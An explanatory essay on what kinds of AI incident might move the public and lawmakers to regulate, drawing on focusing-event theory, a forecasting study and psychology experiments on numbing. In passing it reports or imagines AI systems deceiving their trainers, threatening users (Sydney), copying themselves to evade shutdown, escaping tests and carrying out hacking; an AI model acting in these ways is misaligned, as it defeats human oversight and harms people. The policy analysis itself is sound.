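# What kinds of AI incident would persuade the public and politicians that a risk is real

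## The claim that only a disaster will bring action on AI

People who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have long disagreed about what would make governments act on them. The risks range from cyberattacks on infrastructure to people losing control of the systems they have built. Many of those who worry most expect no serious law until an AI system has killed a large number of people or done great economic damage. Their usual example is the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, recounts that fallout spread across Europe and that within five months states had agreed to two binding conventions on nuclear accidents. Such an event is commonly called a warning shot, meaning one that falls short of the worst case but shows people that a larger danger may be real.

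### Two versions of the claim

The strong form of the claim is that only mass deaths or great economic damage will bring action. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, attributes this view to the head of an AI company, whom he does not name. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* reports that this executive expects no effective government intervention before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive even regards such a disaster as the best case, because he thinks that otherwise governments will stay out and a much bigger, perhaps irreversible catastrophe will come later. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* reports that Russell made much the same point at a summit in New Delhi. This is one anonymous person's political forecast, reported second hand. It shows what some people in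 the industry expect, but is very weak evidence of how legislatures behave.

Politicians sometimes describe themselves in similar terms. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and former technology executive, said in the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026), "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." This is a weaker condition than the executive's, because a "holy heck moment" doesn't require a particular number of deaths.

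The weak form of the claim is that abstract failures rarely bring action. An abstract failure is one visible mainly to specialists, with no injured person or disrupted service that others can see. One example is an AI system deliberately underperforming when researchers test its abilities. The Option Space notes that evidence of such behaviour has led to no international action. According to the newsletter, many experts on AI governance reason that the danger is speculative and sounds like science fiction, so officials and the public will struggle to take it seriously until something concrete happens. People often move from this to the stronger claim that a clear case of harm may be necessary, without noticing that they have done so. But even if abstract failures rarely bring action, something concrete that is not a disaster still could, such as a demonstration, a near miss or a single identifiable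 victim.

John Sherman, formerly director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, said he hoped for a warning shot within the year, something bad that was undeniably caused by AI. This hope assumes that a disaster would be enough to produce good policy, or would at least make it likely. The executive whom Russell reports was mainly making a different claim, that a disaster is necessary, and either claim could be true without the other.

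Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event Where Their Tech Causes a Horrific Catastrophe* relays a report by The Economist that some AI executives fear an accident that would turn the public against AI. Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, compares such an accident to the Hindenburg disaster, after which he says the airship was a dead technology. A backlash of this kind, against the technology itself, might come with or without new safety rules.

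### Size and the other properties of an incident

"AI incident" here means an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared official definitions and found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, counts near harms, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development requires that some harm has occurred. The European Union's AI Act also requires harm for what it calls a serious incident, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Most incidents are not warning shots, because they suggest nothing about a larger danger, and a warning shot may involve no harm. The Option Space counts the discovery of the ozone hole as a warning shot and, more tentatively, the release of ChatGPT. If the term is defined that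 broadly, the claim that only a warning shot will bring action is close to a truism.

People who talk of a "Chernobyl-scale" event treat size as what matters, but size can mean the number of victims or the money lost. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, a statute on the most capable AI models, used both measures, tying safety incidents to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or to a billion dollars of damage. The final version dropped that threshold and adopted California's definition, which also counts it as an incident when a model deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even if no one is hurt. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a clause like this determines whether a developer has to report an event that precedes any harm.

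The California clause concerns an event's signal value, which is what people infer from it about the likelihood of worse events, as distinct from the harm it did. A harmless event can have high signal value, while a large accident can have little if everyone regards the cause as well understood and unlikely to recur.

A log file may alarm an engineer, but laypeople would need to see something like a stopped train or a dark street. Suddenness matters partly because it affects blame. In *During Disaster*, a study of how crises reach the political agenda, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) note that officials can respond more easily when people can present an event as unforeseeable, because responsibility then shifts from human failing to chance. This may not help much with AI, because the companies themselves have issued public warnings.

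A warning shot also requires attribution, which means that the public and officials accept that a particular technology caused the harm. Early in the war on Iran, the US military killed more than 160 people in a strike on an elementary school. Tangermann reports that it has refused to say whether AI helped to plan the strike. If AI did play a part, even a disaster with this many victims and worldwide visibility could not serve as an AI warning shot as long as nobody could establish the connection. Attribution is also difficult in less secretive cases. If an AI system disrupted financial markets, investigators would have to separate the model's behaviour from the choices of the firm that deployed it and the actions of anyone who had misused it, whereas radioactive fallout can be traced to a reactor.

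Real disasters tend to combine these properties. Chernobyl was large, sudden and visible, and it became traceable once Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. We therefore cannot tell from Chernobyl which of these properties prompted action. Someone who infers from it that thousands must suffer before anyone acts is assuming that the scale of the disaster was what mattered.

### Attention, belief, support and law

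"Action" is as ambiguous as "disaster". An incident can change how much attention people pay to a subject, whether they believe the risk is real, whether they support a rule against it, and whether that rule becomes binding law.

Attention is the easiest to measure. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of infectious diseases in the New York Times and in the Congressional Record, which prints what members say on the floor of the US Congress. Measuring belief requires surveys. Attention does not necessarily lead to belief, since someone may read about every AI failure and conclude each time that a careless company was at fault. Belief does not necessarily lead to support either. A voter or a president may accept that the danger is real and still oppose regulation for fear of losing a technological race. Binding law means a statute or treaty that obliges somebody to do something, which excludes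 declarations, inquiries and voluntary pledges.

Events in Washington in September 2026 show that a warning about AI can attract wide attention without producing a law. A researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic warned that the laboratories were building systems they would not be able to control, and the warning went viral. Dozens of lawmakers then promoted proposals, including a new federal agency and "kill switches" for dangerous systems. Yet Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reported little indication that Congress would pass the first federal laws overseeing AI models. The Associated Press found that members of both parties agreed more guardrails were needed, but that even narrow attempts had failed. On 23 October, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) still described Congress and the president as far from consensus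 on the government's role.

Even a law passed after a disaster may change little. DeLeo and colleagues caution that many such laws only send more money to existing institutions, without anyone closely examining whether the old policy had worked.

### Policy windows and focusing events

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) gives political scientists' standard account of why the same kind of event leads to law at one time and to nothing at another. Drawing on interviews with people in American health and transport policy, Kingdon described three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that compete for officials' attention, which officials learn about from statistics, feedback on existing programmes, or a crisis. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have worked out. The politics stream consists of who is in office,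 what interest groups want and how politicians read the national mood. When a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable mood coincide, a policy window opens briefly, and advocates whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs try to push their proposals through it.

An incident mostly affects the first stream. It may also sour the public mood, but legislators still have to draft a bill and assemble a majority. The strong claim therefore assumes either that the other two streams are already in place for AI or that a large enough shock will put them in place.

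Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for the push that can come from a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, narrowed the term in his 1997 book, *After Disaster*. He defined a potential focusing event as a sudden, relatively rare event that is harmful or has its effect by "revealing the possibility of future harms". The harm must be one that falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time.

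Under the second condition, an event with no victims can qualify if it shows what harm might come, so Birkland's definition allows for signal value and sets no minimum number of deaths. The condition about a definable community is harder for AI incidents to meet, because one model may do a little harm to each of a million users in many countries. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such harm among the open problems of their field.

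Birkland says "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much an event will focus attention. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019), a conference paper that revises his earlier theory, calls the theory "retrodictive", meaning that one judges how focal an event was by watching its effects. He had earlier allowed two years for those effects. He adds that an event may not lead to any change.

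After an event, supporters and opponents of a new law compete over timing. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle: the public discovers a problem with alarm, sees what solving it would cost, and loses interest. Birkland accepts the first part of this account but disputes the ending, because some events lead to lasting institutions. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Both sides know that alarm fades, so supporters try to attach their proposal to the event while the alarm lasts, and opponents try to slow things down until discussion turns to costs. Birkland likewise observed in an earlier article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), that groups often work to expand or contain an issue after an event.

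ChatGPT shows that a window can open without an accident. OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022, and it reached 100 million users in two months. It does not fit Birkland's definition well, because it did no sudden harm to any definable group. It is closer to the powerful symbol in Kingdon's looser version. Kingdon thought that symbols catch on when they capture something people already vaguely sense, which seems to be what happened with ChatGPT.

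The European Union adopted the AI Act, a binding law, without a disaster having come first. The European Commission had already published its first draft in April 2021, and the Council, which represents the member states, was one week from finalising its own version when ChatGPT appeared. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* takes this chronology from an interview with Gabriele Mazzini, the draft's principal author, who complained of "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios". Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, also report that the popularity of such systems took legislators by surprise. The institutions revised the text during negotiations and added separate rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models with many possible uses. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act* presents this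 as a successful adaptation, while Mazzini blames the timing for some of the law's flaws.

Governments elsewhere did less with the window. Britain's summit at Bletchley Park ended in non-binding declarations, although several countries set up AI safety institutes. In the United States, President Biden issued an executive order in 2023, which President Trump rescinded soon after returning to office. A bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards, but little followed. The obvious difference between Brussels and Washington is that Brussels had a draft law ready. But the two also differ in their politics and in the weight of their technology industries, so the comparison cannot show whether the draft explains the different outcomes.

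CAIS's *How the European Parliament Discussed AI* (2026) reports that Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied how the Parliament talked about AI between 2020 and 2024 and found its narratives remarkably stable, with little effect from ChatGPT. The law changed, but the beliefs expressed in Parliament, one of the bodies that made it, hardly did. Perhaps members already thought that AI needed governing and ChatGPT merely revealed a gap in the draft. The example is also limited as evidence because the Act was already on its way, and ChatGPT changed only its contents.

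### The selection problem

People who argue that only a disaster will bring action on AI usually list disasters and the laws that followed them. Even a long list of this kind leaves out disasters that no law followed, laws passed without a disaster, and cases with neither.

| | Binding law followed | No binding law followed |
|---|---|---|
| **Disaster** | Exxon Valdez oil spill (US Oil Pollution Act) | Fukushima nuclear accident (at the international level); most US school shootings |
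| **No disaster** | Antarctic Treaty; Outer Space Treaty; EU AI Act | US Senate group's AI report of 2024 |

A disaster does not always bring strong action. Fukushima had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but the international response was a non-binding action plan. School shootings win attention every time but seldom lead to law. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the conflict, in which each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem. There is also evidence that a disaster is not always necessary, since states negotiated the treaties on Antarctica and outer space before any major disaster there. These are anticipatory laws, which address a danger before it has done the harm they are meant to prevent. A defender of the claim that AI needs a disaster can answer that AI is a harder case because countries and companies are competing over it, and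 The Option Space makes the same point about international agreements. That argument is reasonable, but it rests on the features of AI rather than on historical evidence.

Testing the weak claim requires knowing how often law follows a concrete harm, and how often it follows an abstract failure or a mere warning. These rates are hard to calculate because few people keep a record of the reports and warnings that led to no law, which belong in the lower right cell. Choosing well-known cases also introduces bias, because an accident that changed nothing is less likely to become famous. The Option Space chose its cases partly because they were well documented and often came up in discussions of AI. It also chose cases with varied outcomes, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. The remedy is to collect events of a given type regardless of what followed, as Birkland did with earthquakes,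 hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

Explaining political action by the size of an accident can also be circular. If a law follows an accident, people say the accident was big enough, and if none follows, they say it will take a bigger one, so no result could count against the claim. The claim is testable only if its proponents name the threshold for action beforehand, in deaths or dollars, as the drafters of the RAISE Act once did for a different purpose. The threshold here is the point at which pressure for a response overcomes the resistance of institutions and opponents.

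People tend to give all the credit for a law to the event just before it. Research that DeLeo and colleagues cite suggests that opportunities to change policy arise as experience with a problem accumulates, including the experience of neighbouring jurisdictions, and that a single event tends not to create one by itself. A list that pairs each law with the disaster just before it leaves out the earlier accidents and the years of drafting.

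## What AI researchers and forecasters think an incident would change

Some AI governance researchers doubt that people would recognise a warning shot when it came, though hopes for one usually assume they would. In August 2026, a group of these researchers proposed eight conditions that an event would have to meet before it brought an effective response. They want an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general-purpose AI because they believe that a superintelligence, meaning an AI more intelligent than any human, would kill everyone. They therefore count a response as effective only if it helps to prevent that, which is a much stricter standard than passing a law.

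### Eight conditions for a warning shot

The event has to be likely to happen, and it has to come while governments can still do something useful. It should be visceral, so that people notice and feel it, and sudden, so that they experience it together instead of gradually getting used to it. It should also be unexpected, since people don't revise their beliefs over something they had fully predicted. The public has to attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was responsible. It has to produce backlash against AI development rather than demand for more AI as a defence. Finally, a response has to be available, meaning a worked-out policy with well-placed advocates, which is roughly what Kingdon called the policy stream.

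An event with an 80% chance of meeting each of the eight conditions would have only a 17% chance of meeting them all if the conditions were independent. The chance is probably higher because the conditions are related. A sudden event, for example, is also more likely to be visceral. An event might also succeed without fully meeting every condition, since the people who proposed them treat most of them as matters of degree. They concede that society might wake up without a sudden event, though they think it much harder.

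Not every kind of law needs all eight either, as ChatGPT's effect on the EU's AI Act showed. Backlash is necessary mainly for people who want to stop or slow AI. A rule that requires companies to report incidents could pass with votes from legislators who are enthusiastic about AI.

### A cyberattack on critical infrastructure

Attacks on power, water and fuel supplies are the easiest case to assess, because hackers carried out several before capable AI existed. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021, a ransomware gang broke into the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company suspended the pipeline and paid a $4.4 million ransom. AI now does much of the work in some hacking operations. In 2025, Anthropic partly disrupted one in which its programming tool, Claude Code, had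 carried out most of the steps by itself. Attackers later used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies.

So an attack of this kind is fairly likely. For *The Big One* (2026), Axios asked seven former officials and security experts what a major AI-enabled attack would look like, and several said that utilities were vulnerable. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) covers a broader survey, in which researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. The experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so the survey doesn't show that experts expect mass deaths.

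Other factors could make a severe attack less likely. Defenders may get early access to powerful models and repair weaknesses before attackers find them. Criminals may prefer smaller targets, because holding a city's water supply to ransom draws the authorities' full attention. An attack large enough to shock a country seems more likely to have a political or military motive. It would probably come early enough for a government to respond, since current AI systems can already do much of the work of an attack and a government can still function after an outage.

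Whether the public would feel an attack on infrastructure depends on what stops working. The Colonial Pipeline attackers never touched its control systems, but drivers queued for petrol and panic-bought it, prices rose and the White House stepped in. The attacks on the Ukrainian grid were technically more sophisticated but left little impression outside the security profession. This suggests that disruption to daily life matters more than technical skill or physical damage. The comparison is imperfect, though, because it measures impact by what Americans remember, and the Ukrainian power cuts were far away and lasted only hours.

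Cyberattacks are less likely to seem sudden or surprising. Newspapers report them constantly, films have depicted the worst ones for decades, and experts have warned of them for years. If each attack is slightly worse than the last, there may never be a moment when people decide that things have changed. A cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, for instance, and nobody has yet confirmed what part AI played. An attack would surprise people only if it were unusually severe or if AI contributed something they had not thought possible.

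Attribution is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because attackers now use AI so widely that it will almost certainly play some part in the next major attack, and investigators can sometimes detect it. In the Mexican case, the speed at which the attackers changed their code showed that they were using AI. But AI's involvement doesn't settle who or what was to blame. An Axios report of October 2026, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), describes an alleged Chinese hacker who used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. Axios gave this as an example of the damage one person can do, but Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* blamed "rogue AI agents" when it retold the story. The public might also blame AI for more than it did, and a correction from investigators could then weaken the case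 for a law.

The weakest point is the claim that an attack would cause a backlash against AI. After the 2025 operation, Anthropic argued that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it crucial for defence. Many security professionals agree, so the most likely demand after an attack is for defenders to have more AI. If a hostile state carried out the attack during a wider conflict, people would be angry at that state. Opinion could still turn against AI if the disruption lasted long enough for people to conclude that the defences were not working.

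The researchers did not grade events on whether a response would be available, because they thought this depends little on the type of event. But the type of event does limit the possible responses to a cyberattack. A legal power to switch off a company's model would not work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A large cyberattack would probably attract attention and convince people that AI can be dangerous, but it might therefore lead to spending on security without any limit on AI development.

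### A pandemic made with AI

A pandemic that someone created with the help of AI could kill millions, and it would easily be visceral, sudden and unexpected. The eight conditions suggest that it would not be a far more powerful warning than a power cut, although on the strong claim it should be.

Scientists often cannot establish where a pandemic began, as with COVID-19 and the influenza of 1918. Even if they traced the pathogen to a laboratory, it might carry no sign that its designer had consulted an AI system. The best evidence would then be the AI company's logs. But companies may keep conversations only if their software has flagged them as dangerous, and software that failed to stop the misuse may also have failed to flag it. The company might prefer to conceal what it found. A careful attacker could also spread the questions over several accounts and models, or use a model that no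 company monitors.

Even if investigators overcame all this, the response to the pandemic would favour faster AI development. Governments would by then be using AI to design vaccines and treatments, and companies have long promoted medicine as one of AI's great benefits. The obvious lesson would be to prepare better for pandemics, for example by having AI systems screen orders for synthetic DNA. A severe pandemic might also fail the test of timeliness, because it could leave governments too overwhelmed to regulate while AI companies carried on much as before.

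This analysis is a judgement about hypothetical events, and some of it could be wrong, for instance if a perpetrator confessed and published their conversations with the AI. But it gives one reason why a larger disaster could be a poorer warning than a smaller one. A pandemic kills more people than an outage, but its cause is harder to identify.

### How near misses become normal

A campaigner for a pause in AI development thinks a disaster would usually lead to confusion, then misattribution, then acceptance. In her imagined example, an AI system that manages intensive-care equipment decides that patients would suffer less if they were dead, and kills several thousand. The deaths come to light one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power failure and another a faulty software update, while lawyers look for whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find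 the true cause, most of the public has lost interest, and some people dispute what the case means.

She argues that an event works as a warning only if people can quickly see that it confirms something they had already recognised as a sign of danger, and if it points to a next step. She left her job to campaign because of ChatGPT, having already thought hard about what it would imply if a computer could converse. She contrasts this with an experiment at Anthropic in which a model appeared to deceive its trainers. Researchers had long said that such a finding would be a reason to stop, but when it came they argued about whether it was really what they had meant.

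The hospital story is invented, and she arranged its details to produce confusion. By contrast, Colonial Pipeline's customers knew within days why there was no petrol. She also leads a public education campaign, so she has a stake in concluding that education decides whether a warning works. Still, the quarrel over the Anthropic experiment is a real example of specialists disagreeing about a sign they had named in advance. Her account is also in tension with the condition that the event be unexpected. People need enough preparation to understand the event, but hearing many detailed predictions of it may stop it from surprising them.

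The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, goes further and argues that there will be no warning shots at all, because a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern uses the term only for events in which nothing bad happened. People can disagree about whether such an event shows that disaster was close or that the safeguards worked, so someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot hasn't said what kind of event would convince them.

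Gwern's main example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened some users in 2023. Sydney couldn't carry out its threats, so people found them funny. Microsoft patched the behaviour, users made jokes and songs about it, and similar behaviour in later models surprised nobody. Gwern argues that an AI's early attempts to do harm will tend to look incompetent, and that this makes them comical in the same way as a small child's threat to kill someone. People laugh at the child because they know that nearly all children grow up to be harmless, but they don't know this about AI.

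Accident investigators call the general process the normalisation of deviance. Staff at a factory notice a fault, nothing explodes, and they take this as evidence that the fault is tolerable. After the eventual explosion, investigators find a long series of warnings that everyone had learned to ignore. Gwern sees the same reasoning when people cite the Cold War's many near misses as evidence that nuclear war was never going to break out. Armed robots may be another case. Police drones that dropped tear gas in 2018 and 2024 caused regional outrage but no lasting response, and most coverage of robot assaults in Ukraine appears as defence industry news.

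Gwern's argument is strongest against relying on near misses. It doesn't show that people would explain away an event with victims, which Gwern would call a disaster. The Cold War example also has a weakness, since a near miss that led officials to improve their safeguards would make a less memorable story than one they ignored. Asking people beforehand what would change their minds would partly remedy the circularity. Some AI safety researchers have proposed describing a demonstration to officials, such as a model breaking its security controls to copy itself elsewhere, and getting them to agree in advance that success would require action. However, when one researcher was asked what it would take, he or she said that an AI would have to seize control of a data centre, and by then it might be too late to respond.

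### Whether politicians would act to save themselves

Another AI researcher has replied that this gives too much weight to the idea that a disaster is needed. On this view, people have not been paying attention to the risk or have not understood it, rather than being indifferent to it, and that can change without deaths. Public statements by experts and less harmful events, such as the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, have already drawn attention to the subject. Job losses might create demand for limits on AI even if no system ever escaped control.

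The reply also argues that politicians would act out of self-interest. They could wait for an oil spill or a contaminated medicine before acting, because the likely victims were other people. A loss of control over AI could kill the politicians too, perhaps without any smaller disaster first. Once they understood this, they would treat the risk as they treat the threat of war with a rival power. The reply cites nuclear weapons as a precedent, because governments grasped their importance before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament but disagreed about the details.

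The comparison supports half of the argument. Physicists' calculations persuaded governments to take seriously a weapon that nobody had seen, so officials can act on an abstract danger. But they responded by building the weapon before an enemy could. The professed agreement on disarmament came only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the two governments still went on to build large arsenals that endangered their own leaders, so fear for one's own life evidently does not always prevent an arms race.

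A defender of the reply could argue that a government can hope to control its own bombs, whereas a superintelligence that nobody could control would threaten the country that built it as much as any other. A leader who believed this would gain nothing by building it first. But this argument depends on leaders accepting that companies would lose control, a claim they have found too abstract. Some already accept it. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that it shouldn't take a catastrophe to bring about regulation. Warnings persuaded both of them, but President Trump, who has received the same warnings, has rejected federal regulation.

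### What forecasters said would change their minds

The reply also assumes that people who understood the argument would come to share the concern. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a study directly relevant to this assumption. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, ran the study in April and May 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and two were experts in relevant subjects. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

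The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either human extinction or a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. The median sceptic began at 0.10% and the median concerned participant at 25%. Over eight weeks they read, debated online and questioned one another in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. By the end each side could summarise the other's arguments well, but the medians had moved only to 0.12% and 20%.

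These sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning, but said they would respond to real-world demonstrations. The researchers asked both groups how their estimates would change if various things happened by 2030, including "escalating warning shots". The report's main text defines these as two separate events in which AIs kill large, increasing numbers of people. A member of the research team later explained that large amounts of damage could also count, and an informal summary puts the scale at 100,000 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage.

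Participants answered most questions in about ten minutes and spent about an hour on a few. The two versions of a question sometimes produced very different answers.

| If this happens by 2030 | Time spent | Sceptics' median estimate | Likelihood ratio implied for sceptics | Concerned group's median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating warning shots | 1 hour | 1.3% | 13 | 17% |
| Escalating warning shots | 10 minutes | 0.32% | 3.2 | 37% |
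| A separate question labelled "Warning shot" | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 2.5 | 32% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 1 hour | 1.0% | 10 | 25% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate and avoid shutdown | 10 minutes | 0.25% | 2.5 | 20% |

The same informal summary wrongly says that escalating warning shots would move the sceptics from 0.10% to only 0.25%. The 0.25% is their answer to the separate "Warning shot" question. By coincidence, it is also the chance they gave, in the hour-long version, that escalating warning shots would happen. The summary is right that a finding about replication and shutdown would move them from 0.10% to 1.0%, but only for the hour-long version. The question about that finding asked whether an evaluation group would conclude that the best models could devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild".

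The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an event counts as evidence. Here it is how many times likelier the event would be if AI were going to cause an existential catastrophe than if it were not. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the event = likelihood ratio × odds before the event,

where the odds for a probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). A probability of 0.10% corresponds to odds of about 0.0010 and a probability of 1.3% to odds of about 0.0132, so the hour-long answers imply a ratio of about 13. The mistaken figure of 0.25% would have implied about 2.5.

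A ratio of 13 is strong evidence, even though 1.3% still looks small. A sceptic would need evidence with a ratio of about 333 to move from 0.10% to the concerned group's 25%. On a logarithmic scale, which suits evidence because the ratios multiply, 13 covers a little under half that distance. The estimate stays low partly because these sceptics thought it extremely difficult to kill every human being, and two disasters would not prove otherwise.

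The deaths added surprisingly little. A finding by evaluators, with no victims, would move the sceptics nearly as much as two events with many dead. The likelihood ratios are 10 for the finding and 13 for the deadly events in the hour-long versions, and 2.5 and 3.2 in the quick ones. It would have a similar effect if superforecasters as a group came to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, which would raise the median sceptic's estimate to 1.0%. An incident might therefore persuade some people indirectly, by first changing the minds of those whose judgement they trust.

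These are medians from 11 people, and the likelihood ratios are rough. In the ten-minute version of the replication question, the concerned group's median was 20% if evaluators made the finding and 12% if they did not. Both are below the group's starting point of 25%. That would be incoherent for any one person, but it can happen here because the medians can come from different people. Superforecasters are also unusually willing to revise their beliefs in response to technical evidence, so voters and legislators may give much more weight to deaths.

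The estimates also don't show what the sceptics would have wanted governments to do. One sceptic called a 1% risk high, and another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity. After two disasters that killed many people, someone might demand strict regulation and still think extinction very unlikely.

In the hour-long version, the concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 17% when they assumed that disasters had killed many people. A member of the research team has said that the main reason was the expected response to the disasters, which a conditional forecast has to include. If AI killed large numbers of people before 2030, governments might impose controls while the systems were still too weak to kill everyone. Such disasters would also make it less likely that the first unmistakable sign of danger would be the final catastrophe.

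Other considerations raise the estimate. Early disasters would suggest that dangerous systems were arriving sooner and that companies could not control them, which may be why the estimate rose to 37% in the ten-minute version. One concerned participant, writing about the replication question, thought the finding would shorten the time available but also make an adequate policy response more likely, and could not say which effect was larger. The type of disaster also matters. The team member suggested that an event in which AI took over administrative functions without killing anyone might not provoke a reaction that reduces the risk.

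Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the study, and three of them gave the public and official response to GPT-4 as a reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because the public had started to take the subject seriously. They thought attention alone had made a catastrophe less likely, even though no AI disaster had occurred. Some of them also expected further laws from the United States, but these did not follow.

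### Executives planning for the aftermath

Axios reported on 9 October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophic AI event. According to the text in Ya Libnan, many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, internet connections, or even power and water. The attack might come from a group of AI agents that had escaped from a test, or from a person misusing a model already on the market.

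Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned the month before that a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* reports that Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea "far-fetched". OpenAI told Axios that it used its exercises to prepare for a range of situations and did not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

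Axios did not name the insiders or say how many there were, so their forecast deserves little weight as a probability, though anyone will be able to check it by October 2027. The forecast is more informative about what the industry believes would move the public. The executive whom Stuart Russell described expected nothing to happen before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. The planners in the Axios report expect a revolt after an outage, and their scenarios do not depend on a particular number of deaths. They think the public would turn on the companies' leaders, and on President Trump for his reluctance to regulate.

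The planners are less sure that a revolt would produce a workable law. They assume that the Democrats will gain ground in the November elections and move quickly to shut AI down. But they also expect the party to be divided, Congress not to understand the technology, and the economy to depend heavily on building data centres. Current proposals range from a ban on superintelligence to a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced systems. The kill switch has some support in both parties and in the industry, but experts question whether anyone could switch off every system. A Democratic aide was more hopeful, noting that the parties worked together during the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic.

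Most of the planning concerns whether a response will be available, the condition that the researchers did not grade. The executives believe that regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the policies that politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe. The companies are hurrying to educate members of Congress, and Digital Trends says they hope to do so before legislators start drafting laws in anger. If they succeed, the proposals most readily available after an attack may be ones that the companies helped to write.

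## Experiments on how people react to numbers, victims and abstract risks

Predictions of a public revolt after an AI disaster depend on assumptions about how people react to harm. Psychologists have tested several of these assumptions, mostly in studies about refugees, hungry children and nuclear reactors rather than AI. For example, if only mass deaths will bring action, concern should keep growing with the death toll, and if people ignore abstract failures, they should care more about a harm they can picture.

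### Whether concern grows with the number of deaths

In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) argued that people place less value on saving a given number of lives when more lives are in danger. They called this "psychophysical numbing" and thought people judged human lives in much the same way as they perceive light and sound. Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner had found in the 19th century that people notice a change in a light or sound more easily when it is large relative to what was there before, as when a candle is lit in a dark room rather than in sunlight.

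The researchers ran their experiments in the mid-1990s, basing them on the crisis in which more than a million refugees had fled from Rwanda into Zaire. In one experiment, 162 students at the University of Oregon considered whether a small country should send a plane with water-purification equipment to refugee camps. The plane could keep about 1,500 sick people alive each day wherever it went. It might raise the supply of clean water from 5% to 50% of what was needed in a camp of 11,000 refugees, and from 5% to 7% in a camp of 250,000. On a scale from 0 to 8, the students rated the benefit at 6.46 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones. They chose to send the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones 59% of the time. The researchers had already excluded students who wrongly thought that the plane would save more people in the small camps.

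In another experiment, 165 students imagined that they chaired a medical charity and named the smallest number of lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65% set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, and their median was 100.

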